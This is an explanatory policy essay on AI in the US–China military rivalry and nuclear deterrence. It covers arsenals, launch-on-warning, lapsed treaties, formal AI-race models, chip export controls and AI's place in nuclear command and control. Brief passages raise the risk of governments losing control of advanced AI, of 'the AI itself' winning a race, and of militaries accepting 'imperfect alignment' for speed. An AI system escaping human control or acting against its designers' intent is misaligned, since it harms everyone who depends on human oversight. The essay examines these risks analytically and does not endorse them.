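# AI, the US–China arms race and weapons of mass destruction

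## What nuclear deterrence rests on, and what the two states have

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and the armed forces of both are building it into their intelligence work, weapons and command systems. Both also have nuclear weapons, and China is enlarging its arsenal, which no treaty caps. Weapons of mass destruction are nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and AI raises different worries about them. The main worry about chemical and biological weapons is that AI could help more people make them. Nine states already hold thousands of nuclear weapons, and the worry there is that AI could make a leader more likely to fire them, or less sure that the country's own weapons would survive if the other side fired first.

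### Deterrence by retaliation

No existing defence could reliably stop a large nuclear missile attack. Nuclear-armed states therefore rely on deterrence by retaliation, which means preventing an attack by threatening the attacker with unbearable damage in return. A Soviet leader in 1975 could have destroyed Washington, but American missiles would have destroyed Moscow within hours.

The threat of retaliation depends on the weapons that would survive an attack. Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. A missile submarine that no enemy can find gives its owner this ability even if every missile on land is destroyed. Counterforce, which weakens this ability, is an attack on an opponent's nuclear weapons and their command system rather than its cities, such as a salvo aimed at missile silos in the Gobi desert rather than at Shanghai.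 A government may improve its counterforce only to limit the damage in a war it did not start, but to its opponent it looks able to strike first and escape retaliation.

Crisis stability is a condition in which neither side gains by striking first in a crisis. If two rivals each have several submarines at sea that the other cannot locate, neither gains from a surprise attack, because the other would still retaliate. But submarines can also weaken this stability. Kristensen and Korda (2026) point out in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, that submarines are hard to attack by surprise, but that one close to an enemy's coast can hit its targets much faster than a land-based missile could.

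A state that doubts its weapons would survive an attack can adopt launch on warning, which means firing them when sensors report one coming, before it lands. The obvious risk is that the alert may be false. No first use is a pledge never to be the first to use nuclear weapons, even when losing a conventional war. China has made this pledge and the United States has not. Launch on warning is hard to reconcile with such a pledge, because a launch on a false warning would be first use.

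### The arsenals

Almost every public figure for these forces is an estimate. China has never disclosed the size of its arsenal, and the most widely used numbers come from a small team at the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a research organisation. The team bases its estimates on satellite images, parade footage and government statements. The table gives its figures for early 2026, taken from *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a page that has been updated since it was first posted.

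| State | Deployed | In storage for military use | Military stockpile | Retired, awaiting dismantlement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,770 | 1,930 | 3,700 | 1,342 | 5,042 |
| Russia | 1,796 | 2,604 | 4,400 | 1,020 | 5,420 |
| China | 34 | 586 | 620 | none counted | 620 |

A deployed warhead sits on a missile or at a base with the aircraft or short-range weapons that would deliver it. The stockpile also includes warheads that the military keeps in storage and could load later. American planners regard their 1,930 stored warheads as a "hedge" against technical or political surprises, according to the federation's *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (2026).

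Much of the argument about China depends on whether people are counting stockpiled or deployed warheads. The United States has about six times as many warheads as China in its stockpile, and about fifty times as many deployed. China's deployed total is itself uncertain. Kristensen and Korda say "perhaps up to 34", based partly on private remarks by US officials about what Chinese submarines carry. They estimate that between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads worldwide are on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American.

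Of the two arsenals, China's is the one that is growing. China had about 290 warheads in 2019, according to *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026), and has more than doubled that number since. In its December 2025 annual report on the Chinese military, the US defence department again projected over 1,000 by 2030, while noting that the stockpile had stayed in the "low 600s" through 2024 and that production had slowed. SIPRI's estimates show about 20 new warheads in 2025, as El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030* reported in November 2026. Going from 620 to 1,000 in the four years to January 2030 would require adding 95 a year.

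A Chinese arsenal of 1,000 warheads is possible but not certain. American agencies have projected too many before. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the Defense Intelligence Agency projected in 1984 that China would have more than 800 warheads by 1994, and in 1999 that it would have over 460 by 2020, more than twice the number the Pentagon reported for that year. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues can match the Pentagon's current count from the missiles they can see only by assigning up to 160 warheads to silos that China is still bringing into service. They also judge that China has enough plutonium and enriched uranium for roughly 1,000 warheads and would need to produce more to go far beyond that. Zhang thinks this constraint is weaker than people often assume.

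Since 2020 China has built 320 silos in three northern fields: 120 at Yumen, 110 at Hami and 90 at Yulin. They are designed for solid-fuelled intercontinental missiles, which crews can fire without fuelling them first. China is also building 30 silos further south for older liquid-fuelled missiles. The Pentagon reported in December 2025 that China had probably loaded missiles into more than 100 of the northern silos. Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, wrote that his team had not found enough evidence in commercial satellite images to corroborate this, but that the Pentagon may have intercepts or human sources that outsiders lack. Even the missiles in loaded silos may carry no warheads in peacetime.

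For now, China's missile submarines give it a much weaker second-strike capability than American submarines give the United States. On 6 July 2026, China fired a missile from a submarine into the Pacific. Kristensen and colleagues believe it was a JL-2 flying its full range, more than 7,200 kilometres, for the first time. From waters near China, that is enough to reach Guam, Hawaii or Alaska, but not the rest of the United States. The newer JL-3 flies about 10,000 kilometres and could reach the American north-west from China's northern waters, but not from the South China Sea, beside the submarines' home base. China's six missile submarines are noisy by American and Russian standards, so in a war they would probably stay in protected waters close to home.

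### Why a small force worries about survival

Suppose an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each enemy missile and, unrealistically, that each missile's fate is independent of the others. If the enemy has 300 missiles, 15 survive on average, and the chance that none survives is negligible. If it has 20, one survives on average, and the chance that none does is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36 per cent. If the attacker also has a missile defence that stops half of the missiles fired back, the chance that no missile gets through rises to about 60 per cent against the force of 20 but stays below 0.1 per cent against the force of 300.

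The figures are invented, but 20 is close to the 18 silos China had for its largest missiles before the build-up. The independence assumption also makes the defender look safer than it would be, because one strike on a command post, or one new method of finding mobile launchers, could lead to the loss of many missiles at once. Chinese military researchers fear that American AI could provide such a method, according to a New York Times review of their studies reported by the French technology site Clubic.

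Zhang, who works from Chinese-language sources, argues that China is expanding its nuclear force to meet the same standard as before, a reliable ability to strike back, against a different opponent. In this account, China sized its force in the 1980s to retaliate against Soviet cities and stopped building once its leaders thought it could. That force could barely have retaliated against the United States, which was then almost an ally. After 2011 Chinese leaders came to see the United States as their main adversary, and in the military reforms of 2015–16 they settled the scale of the new force, chiefly with American counterforce and missile defences in mind.

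Marshall Billingslea, a former US arms control envoy, told the Senate in December 2025 that China seeks "at a minimum" parity with the United States and, he believes, superiority, according to Lokmat Times' *US Senate sounds alarm on China’s nuclear surge, AI war risks* (2025). The warhead numbers do not support him so far. Even 1,500 warheads by 2035, a projection the Pentagon has dropped from its recent reports, would be less than half the current American stockpile. His case is stronger on launchers, since Kristensen and Korda estimate that China already has more launchers for intercontinental missiles than either the United States or Russia. But a government worried about whether its missiles would survive an attack would also build many silos, because the attacker would have to destroy each one. Kristensen and colleagues doubt that there was a single motive, and list national prestige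 and the arsenals of Russia and India alongside the fear of a first strike.

Survival seems the best explanation for most of the build-up, but the new force may serve other purposes too. China's official policy is no first use "at any time and under any circumstances", yet Chinese officials have said privately in the past that they reserve the right to use nuclear weapons if someone attacks their nuclear forces with conventional weapons. The Pentagon thinks Beijing would probably consider using nuclear weapons first if defeat over Taiwan gravely threatened the Communist Party's rule. A larger force would give Chinese leaders more options in such a war. It could also make them calmer, as Kristensen and colleagues observe, because they would have less reason to fear losing all their nuclear weapons in the first hour.

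### Is China moving to launch on warning?

The Pentagon believes China is pursuing an "early warning counterstrike", a launch made after sensors detect an attack but before the warheads explode. Part of the evidence is China's early-warning satellites. It probably had five by early 2025, and they can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command centre within three to four minutes. Large ground radars could then confirm the attack. Korda notes that the United States and Russia also require two different kinds of sensor to detect an attack before they would retaliate. An intercontinental missile flies for roughly half an hour, so such a system would leave Chinese leaders some time to act, though much less if a submarine fired from nearby.

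The Pentagon says Chinese rocket units also train to launch on warning. Kristensen and colleagues describe a November 2021 drill in which umpires told a battalion that an enemy missile would destroy it in five minutes. The standard response was to evacuate, but the commander ordered his troops to launch from where they stood. It is unclear from accounts of the drill whether the battalion's missiles were nuclear or conventional.

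However, China keeps nearly all its warheads apart from its missiles, and it cannot launch on warning with warheads that are still in a depot. In April 2026 the Chinese government again described a "moderate" level of alert in normal times, which the Central Military Commission, the body that commands the armed forces, would raise under nuclear threat. It said China would strike back once it "suffers a nuclear attack". Xi Jinping has also purged the leadership of the Rocket Force, which makes it less plausible that he would give its officers live warheads in peacetime. Silos and satellites would be just as useful if China only wanted to disperse and ready its forces quickly in a crisis. Kristensen and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not establish a formal change of posture.

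Billingslea told the senators that China "is moving to a launch-on-warning posture". A safer claim is that China is acquiring the means for one. The difference might disappear in a crisis, when China would move the warheads out of their depots and the satellites would already be in operation. In peacetime, warheads on the missiles in the new silos would be a sign of the posture, but none have been publicly confirmed so far.

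### The treaties that lapsed

The 2010 New START treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, meaning warheads for long-range missiles and heavy bombers. It expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor, and for the first time since 1972 no agreement limits these weapons. Shortly before the expiry, Knox (2026) estimated in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits*, written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, that the two countries could deploy hundreds more warheads within weeks and double their deployed forces within a few years. The warheads for the first step are already in storage.

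China never belonged to New START, but its nuclear build-up helped to end the treaty. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, names Russia's war in Ukraine and American concern about China's arsenal as the two main obstacles to an extension. China has consistently refused three-way reduction talks with the United States and Russia, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than theirs.

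Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which is still in force, most states forgo nuclear weapons, and the five recognised nuclear powers, including China, promise to negotiate towards disarmament. Its members review it about every five years. The 2026 conference ended in May without a consensus document, even though the chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles. In September, Kimball (2026) wrote in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the Trump administration had failed to engage constructively with either China or Russia on nuclear weapons since New START ended. On 19 November, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they set no date for it and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

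### Three kinds of AI

People use "AI" for at least three sorts of software in this debate, and a finding about one often tells us little about another.

Rule-based automation is the oldest kind. Programmers write rules for what the machine should do, such as sounding an alarm only if a satellite and a radar both indicate a launch. Anyone with access to the program can read the rules and check them. The system fails when something happens that the programmers did not foresee, and it keeps applying the rules anyway.

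Engineers train a machine-learning program to interpret sensor data by giving it examples, such as thousands of satellite images that people have labelled as showing a missile launcher or not. The program adjusts its internal numbers until its answers match the labels. It can then estimate the probability that a new image shows a launcher. Engineers can measure how often it errs on test images, but that error rate may be a poor guide to its performance once an opponent uses a decoy unlike anything in the training set. Training a program to warn of nuclear attack is especially difficult because there has never been a large nuclear missile attack to learn from, so developers have to rely on tests and simulations.

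General-purpose language models, the technology behind chatbots, learn to produce text by training on enormous quantities of it. They don't have to be designed for a particular question, so an officer could ask one to summarise a day's intelligence or draft options for a response. It would answer fluently whether or not it was right. An agent is a language model with access to other software, which lets it search, write programs and act on the results over many steps. These systems are harder to test than an image classifier because there is no fixed list of things they might do.

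It is hard to establish how much of this has reached nuclear forces. Kristensen and Korda are confident that machine learning now contributes to many of the systems that states use to command those forces. The usual assumption, they write, is that it does supporting work, such as predicting when equipment will need repair, running training simulators and routinely monitoring forces, and has no large part in targeting, launch authority or advice to leaders in a crisis. Outsiders cannot confirm this assumption because every nuclear-armed state keeps these systems secret.

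## Why the United States and China race for AI

Secrecy about military AI is a problem for the two governments as well as for outside researchers. American satellites can count silos at Hami, but they cannot show how well a Chinese program finds submarines, or whether Chinese officers trust it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles. The tests used to judge its abilities are imprecise and often wrong, so the two governments could look at the same evidence and disagree about who is ahead.

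### How a race can start

A government that does not know how advanced its rival's AI is tends to prepare for a bad outcome, even an unlikely one. Suppose American analysts see a one in five chance that China will have software within two years that can reliably track submarines. Officials in Washington would rather justify an unnecessary programme than the loss of a fleet, so they hurry their own software into service, and an easy way to save time is to test it less. Chinese officials learn that the Americans have deployed something, but not that they skipped tests or acted on a one in five chance. China then speeds up its own work, which American officials take as proof that their original fear was right.

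This is a security dilemma, in which one state's defensive measures make another feel less safe, so it arms too. Neither government in the example wants a race, and each could truthfully say it was only responding to the other.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how teams competing to build the first very powerful AI trade safety for speed. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

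A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the teams don't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Skill mostly decides the race when the parameter µ is large, but when µ is small, a team can easily overtake a more skilled one by cutting corners.

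If two teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, either can raise its chance of winning by ε/µ by lowering its safety by a small amount ε. When both teams have safety level s, winning is worth s × e more than losing, so the expected gain is εse/µ. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the chance of disaster is now higher by ε, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/2. The gain and loss are equal at s = µ/(2e), where neither team can do better by changing only its own choice. (If µ is 2e or more, both choose full safety.) With µ and e both equal to 1, each team settles at s = ½ and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If both chose full safety, each would still have an even chance of winning, and its expected payoff would be twice as high.

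Now suppose both teams know which of them is ahead and the size of its lead in capability, Δ. The team behind can win only by setting its safety more than Δ below the leader's level, s, for a payoff of slightly less than s − Δ. Losing would give it a payoff of s(1 − e). It prefers to lose if s is no higher than Δ/e, so the leader cuts its safety to that level. A leader with a narrow lead therefore takes large risks, because its rival could otherwise win by setting its safety only slightly lower than the leader's.

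In a third version each team knows only its own capability, and the weaker teams gamble more. For two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | e = 1, µ = 1 | e = 0.5, µ = 1 | e = 1, µ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 56% | 33% |
| Both teams' | 67% | 42% | 42% |

Halving the enmity or doubling the importance of skill makes every case safer. Oddly, the safest case is the one in which the teams know least. Adding competitors usually increases the danger. With five teams instead of two, the 50 per cent in the table rises to 80.

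The enmity in this model fits two governments. Rendall and his co-authors quote a warning that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival, much as some people in the Cold War preferred nuclear war to defeat. This would put e close to 1, or above 1, which the model does not cover. It also seems right that neither side knows its own capability very well, since nobody knows how hard the remaining problems are.

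Other assumptions in the model fit the United States and China badly. The model's race ends when one team wins, while armies keep adopting AI, one program at a time. Governments do not directly choose the level of safety, s, because several private companies in each country build the most advanced AI systems. The model also has teams choose only once, without negotiating or checking on each other. Safety and speed do not always conflict in military work, since a commander has no use for a drone that attacks his own troops, even if it arrives early. The percentages are therefore not a forecast for the two countries. The model is better evidence that two competitors who both dislike a risk may still take it, and may take more of it as the gap between them closes.

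### What the two governments have announced

Three of President Trump's advisers, including Marco Rubio, wrote in the introduction to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. They argued that whoever has the largest collection of AI companies, models and users will set the world's standards and gain economic and military benefits. The plan's first chapter is about removing regulation. The plan also asks the intelligence agencies to collect information on foreign work on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, and to compare regularly how far American and rival security services have adopted AI.

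The model of Armstrong and his colleagues suggests that better intelligence about a rival could increase the danger. But it leaves out agreements, which neither side would sign without some way of knowing what the other was doing. The plan is also broader than its introduction suggests. It has chapters on testing AI systems and on making them easier to understand and control, and it encourages American companies to release open-weight models, which anyone, including Chinese engineers, can download and modify. The White House accepts this because it wants the world to build on American models, so here it is competing more for customers than for weapons.

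The military strategy is blunter. In a January 2026 memorandum for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the defence department, Pete Hegseth wrote of an "AI arms race" and told commanders that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". An AI system is aligned if it does what its designers or users intend. Hegseth counted testing and certification among the "blockers" that officials must eliminate, and set up a monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. He wanted troops to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release. One of his seven priority projects is to develop AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI may lose funding.

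The memorandum instructs the department to do less testing, which before was only a temptation. It is unclear whether the department will follow that instruction. The strategy was the Pentagon's third of this kind in four years, according to Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026), and its order to make data available centrally repeated a goal that was already four years old. The public text does not mention nuclear weapons, but one project concerns deterrence, and Hegseth put some of the work in classified annexes.

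China set its national goal earlier, in 2017, when its cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Chinese military writers expect "intelligentized" warfare to follow mechanised warfare, fought with tanks and aircraft, and "informatized" warfare, which depends on sensors and networks. In this new kind of warfare, AI would sort information, steer unmanned weapons and help commanders decide faster than their opponents. The People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces, has not finished the earlier stages. The modernisation plan the government announced in March 2026 covers all three stages at once, according to ЦАМТО's *Китай намерен провести модернизацию Вооруженных сил* (2026), a report by a Russian arms-trade research centre.

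On 30 July 2026 Xi Jinping chaired a Politburo study session on military modernisation. According to the official account, Xinhua's *Xi Focus* (2026), he called for more military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies", the gradual development of an "intelligent military system", and rigorous testing under combat-like conditions. AI took up one passage of the session, which also covered Party control, training and corruption, and the account does not mention a race with the United States.

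The two documents show that both leaderships want AI throughout their armed forces, and soon. Xi wants the army to meet its current set of goals by its centenary in 2027. But the documents are too different to support the conclusion that Washington is rushing and Beijing is being careful. Hegseth's is an order to his staff with deadlines, whereas Xinhua's is a state news agency's summary of a leader's remarks, and China does not usually publish the orders that follow.

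### What the available measures show

People usually measure the gap between American and Chinese models by how many months a Chinese developer takes to match an earlier American model's test scores. This measure leaves out models that companies have not made available for testing, and it does not show what armies have done with the models they have. An army with a slightly older model and good data from its own sensors might be ahead of one that has the newest model but does not know how to use it.

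A follower can also close the gap without much original research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) write in *Against racing to AGI* that it can train its model on answers from the leader's model (distillation) or steal the leader's weights, the learned numbers that make the model work. They think AI companies are unlikely to be able to prevent theft by a determined state any time soon. Theft is unnecessary for open-weight models, because both armies can get them on the day of release.

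Military budgets are even less informative. China's official defence budget for 2026 is 1.91 trillion yuan (about $277 billion), 7 per cent more than the year before, according to ЦАМТО, but this total does not show how much goes to AI. Hegseth's memorandum contains no total for AI spending either. He counts on "hundreds of billions" of dollars of private investment in data centres and models that the military can then use, and it is hard to decide how much of a commercial data centre counts as defence spending.

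### The controls on chips

Chips are easier to track. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, and American companies, especially Nvidia, design the best ones. The United States already required licences to export these chips to China and about 40 other countries, or to Chinese companies anywhere. But a Chinese company could still rent time on the same chips in a data centre abroad, for example in Malaysia.

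On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule to close this gap. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a company headquartered in China access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing power. The rule also covers companies from certain other countries and counts the computing power of linked data centres together, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate that the limit equals the computing power of roughly 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

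The rule took effect on 19 November. It also extends the licence requirement to advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for some American-owned businesses. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates. The rule is not a complete ban, because officials will consider licences for the data centres case by case, as Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes. The government also loosened its rules in one respect by cancelling the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which it had never enforced but would have controlled the export of some model weights.

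A large training run uses tens of thousands of chips, so a limit of 750 could hurt Chinese developers who depend on foreign data centres. But the rule gives no information about how many chips they already have in China or how many reach them illegally. The Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) reports suspicions that Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms, has diverted Nvidia chips to China. The limit seems to apply to each data centre or linked group, so a company might stay under it by renting fewer chips at each of several unconnected data centres.

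It is also unclear whether the rule was purely a move in a race. The government issued it just as Trump set off to meet Xi in Shenzhen. According to the news report *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), he often threatens or punishes Beijing over technology before such meetings, and his commerce secretary was under pressure over chip smuggling. The administration had earlier relaxed its controls several times, for example by letting Nvidia sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

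In the model, chip controls can make AI development safer or more dangerous. When both sides know each other's capabilities, the leader's level of safety is Δ/e, where Δ is its lead and e is the enmity between the two sides. Controls that hold China back increase Δ, which gives American developers more room for caution. If the controls also convince Chinese leaders that the United States intends to keep their country down, they increase e as well. A policy that doubled both Δ and e would not change the risk of disaster.

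### Is it an arms race?

Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, has objected to the term "arms race" because, he argues, AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to a missile, and armed forces spend too little on it. An arms race usually means that rivals are building up weapons unusually fast against each other.

The point about electricity is good, but it weakens the point about money. If companies pay to develop technology that armies can adopt, as Hegseth is counting on them to do, military budgets will understate the competition. Modest spending can also frighten a rival a great deal if it buys the right thing. Software that finds mobile missile launchers might cost less than a single warship, and Chinese military researchers already worry that American AI could find them.

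Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write about a different race, the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best humans in every kind of mental work. They define a state as racing if the goal of reaching AGI first drives most of its decisions about AI, and in 2025 they did not think either country was doing so. Governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and companies were giving away many of their best models. In their 2026 article with Rendall, they repeat that China does not appear to be racing, at least in public, and cite researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's finding that "US-associated actors" constructed and promoted nearly all of the story that China is racing. They also cite the relaxed chip controls as a sign that Washington has not consistently raced either. The November rule, which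 appeared about a month later, weakens the chip example but does not affect their evidence about China.

"Arms race" therefore seems a fair description of military adoption of AI, at least on the American side, where the head of the military's own department uses the term. It doesn't fit the pursuit of AGI well, because Americans talk a lot about such a race but there is little public evidence that the Chinese state is trying to win one. Using the same label for both leads people to mistake evidence of ordinary military modernisation in China for evidence that China is trying to dominate the world with AGI.

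Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, raised a separate objection in *AI Is Not an Arms Race* (2023), an essay in *Time*. In a classic arms race, a country that builds faster than its rival can hope to win. With very advanced AI, the winner might be the AI itself, so hurrying could be a mistake even for the country in front.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model this as a game between two states. The table shows what one state gets, first as supporters of racing see it and then with Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's corrections.

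| This state's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4, corrected to 3 | 2, corrected to 1 |

With the original payoffs, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does, but both would be better off if neither raced (3 each) than if both did (2 each). The authors lower the payoff for a race between both states because haste makes catastrophes more likely, including nuclear war. They also lower the payoff for racing alone because they doubt that the winner would dominate everyone else. They conclude that racing is no longer always the better choice.

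The paper's corrected numbers support restraint less than this suggests. Racing now gives the same result as holding back if the rival holds back, and a better one if the rival races (1 instead of 0). A government that saw even a small chance of a Chinese race would still do better to race, as long as its own choice had no effect on China's. The paper argues that it would have an effect, because American racing persuades Chinese leaders that they must race too. If China were certain to race against a racing United States, American restraint would be the better choice on these numbers only if it brought the chance of a Chinese race below two in three. The paper warns against reading much into the exact figures, but its case depends on some condition like this. It takes no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race regardless.

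In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing. He argued that a healthy American lead would be good for safety, since the leader could use part of it for careful work at the most dangerous stage and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. His argument has some support in the model, where a leader far ahead takes fewer risks. Rendall and his co-authors reply that the plan works only if China neither attacks first nor refuses the terms, and if the American government uses its lead for safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration would do so. Hegseth's memorandum supports their doubt as far as military AI is concerned, since he claims that the United States is already ahead there and gives this as a reason to go faster.

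## Where AI enters nuclear command and control

The public text of Hegseth's memorandum leaves out nuclear weapons. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, networks, people and procedures that warn of attack, inform the leader and carry a launch order. Much of the American system is decades old. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) estimates that it includes about 250 separate ground, air and space systems. The military is replacing many of them, and the Congressional Budget Office expects maintenance and modernisation to cost $154 billion from 2025 to 2034. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) points out that this modernisation makes the question of how to add AI more pressing.

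The nuclear command and control system must ensure that the president's launch order always gets through and that no weapon ever goes off without it. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes this as the "always/never" requirement. These two demands conflict. For example, a lock that takes longer to open makes an unauthorised launch harder, but it also slows an authorised one.

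### From the sensors to the president

The process starts with infrared satellites, which detect a missile's hot exhaust within minutes of liftoff. Ground radars in Alaska, Greenland and elsewhere later track the missile's path. Together, the satellites and radars produce a report of how many missiles are flying, where they came from and where they are heading.

Computers have done the first sorting of early warning data from the beginning. *On the Precipice* (Hays 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, recounts that early warning radars automatically filtered clutter out of their returns, and that the satellites of the 1970s compared what they saw with the infrared signatures of missile exhausts. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner 2025), warning systems still use rule-based programs to identify a launch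 and its trajectory, and people then check the result. The Space Force is exploring AI that could better tell a missile from space debris or reflected sunlight, and the Missile Defense Agency has experimented with AI for picking out missile trajectories against a cluttered background.

The next step combines these reports into a judgement about whether an attack is under way. Two different kinds of sensor, working independently, must both indicate an attack. Suppose, with invented figures, that each kind gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. Either one alone would raise a false alarm about every three years, but both would do so on the same day only about once in 2,700 years. Requiring both also raises the chance of missing a real attack. If each kind misses 2 per cent of attacks, the rule would miss about 4 per cent. Machine learning that halved each sensor's misses would bring the total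 back to 2 per cent without relaxing the rule.

The risk of a double false alarm, from satellite and radar together, depends heavily on where engineers put the new program. If a single program interprets both sets of data, one flaw can make it misread both. If one in ten satellite false alarms also made the program misread the radar, a double false alarm would occur about every 27 years instead of every 2,700.

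NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, already has a program, Pathfinder, that combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors. The data used to stay in separate systems, so nobody could see all of it together. Mishra and Reiner report that operators can now assess threats faster, but they do not claim that Pathfinder decides whether an attack is under way.

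New satellites will soon add much more data. The military has certified its current warning satellites for nuclear use, which involves rigorously checking that they will work exactly as they should, even under attack. But it is also deploying larger satellite networks that may contribute to nuclear warning without this certification, and Hays writes that it is deploying them faster than it can decide how to certify them. AI could help combine data of such uneven quality, though it is less clear how far anyone should trust the result when deciding whether to wake the president.

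If the evidence looks serious, officers convene a conference over secure lines. It connects the president with the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the Pentagon's command centre and Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the headquarters in Omaha responsible for nuclear operations. Following a script, the participants first assess the warning data, then confirm the details of the attack and coordinate a response. A final conference oversees the sending of any order. An intercontinental missile leaves perhaps 15 to 30 minutes for this process, and a missile from a nearby submarine leaves only a few.

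Agahi writes that AI could improve how the system processes, verifies and presents warning information, which would help the officers who brief the president. Hays rates automatic sorting of information in command centres as a medium risk, because software that determines what leaders see first also influences what they think is happening.

The president then has to choose a response. A military aide who is always nearby carries the war plans in a briefcase, and STRATCOM can adapt the prepared strikes to the crisis. Its planners use existing plans, intelligence about the enemy and the condition of American forces to give the president a set of options.

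Here Hays suggests decision support, meaning software that sorts information or proposes options for a human who decides. His version would resemble a war game running almost in real time. It would estimate how an adversary might react to each American move, point out options the staff had missed, and show the president trade-offs, including diplomatic responses, rather than a yes-or-no choice. This seems the hardest proposal to test, because there is no record of nuclear wars against which to check a prediction of how Xi would respond to a limited strike. Hays puts AI advice in his highest risk category if leaders treat it as authoritative under the time pressure of a fast-moving crisis.

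### From the order to the weapons

A president who decides to launch proves his identity with codes from a card he keeps on or near him. The Pentagon's command centre turns the decision into an emergency action message, a short encrypted order, and sends it to the missile crews, bombers and submarines. The crews check it against sealed codes they hold, and at least two people must act to carry it out. Most American nuclear weapons also have permissive action links, electronic locks that open only with an authorised code.

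AI might help detect a forged or corrupted order. However, Hays notes that the designers of the locks on nuclear weapons slowed the process to leave time for human oversight, while engineers tend to build AI for speed. General Anthony Cotton, who led US Strategic Command until 2025, said AI should never make the decision to use nuclear weapons, and most analysts agree with him.

The order travels by several routes in case an attack destroys some of them. It goes by satellite, by ordinary radio, and by aircraft that trail long antennas and transmit at very low frequencies, which submarines can receive under water. AI could detect jamming or a cyberattack and reroute messages faster than a human operator. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research arm, is developing software agents to defend important military networks, and the Space Force has planned its next generation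 of hardened communications satellites so that it can add AI later. But Hays warns that rerouting could accidentally leave out someone whose decision matters, in effect handing authority to whoever was still connected.

Machine-learning programs also help maintain this equipment by predicting, from past faults and current readings, which part will fail next, so that technicians can replace it first. Hays rates this a low risk. A mistaken prediction may lead to an unnecessary repair, but a technician can inspect the part before removing it.

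Cyber defence programs examine traffic on a network and flag or block anything unusual. They matter more as the military replaces analogue equipment with digital equipment, which is exposed to new kinds of attack. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress requires the Pentagon to assess every year how well NC3 would withstand cyberattacks. Cortino and Murphy worry that attackers could also use AI to disrupt orders or sensor data, or to interfere with part of the system in a way that looked like another state preparing for war.

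The same system would have to work after a nuclear attack. Staff would need to find out which submarines, silos, bombers and radio links had survived before the president could decide whether to continue or end the war. AI could combine satellite, radar and signals data to estimate this quickly, but the attack might have destroyed many of the sensors that supply the data.

### The link to conventional command networks

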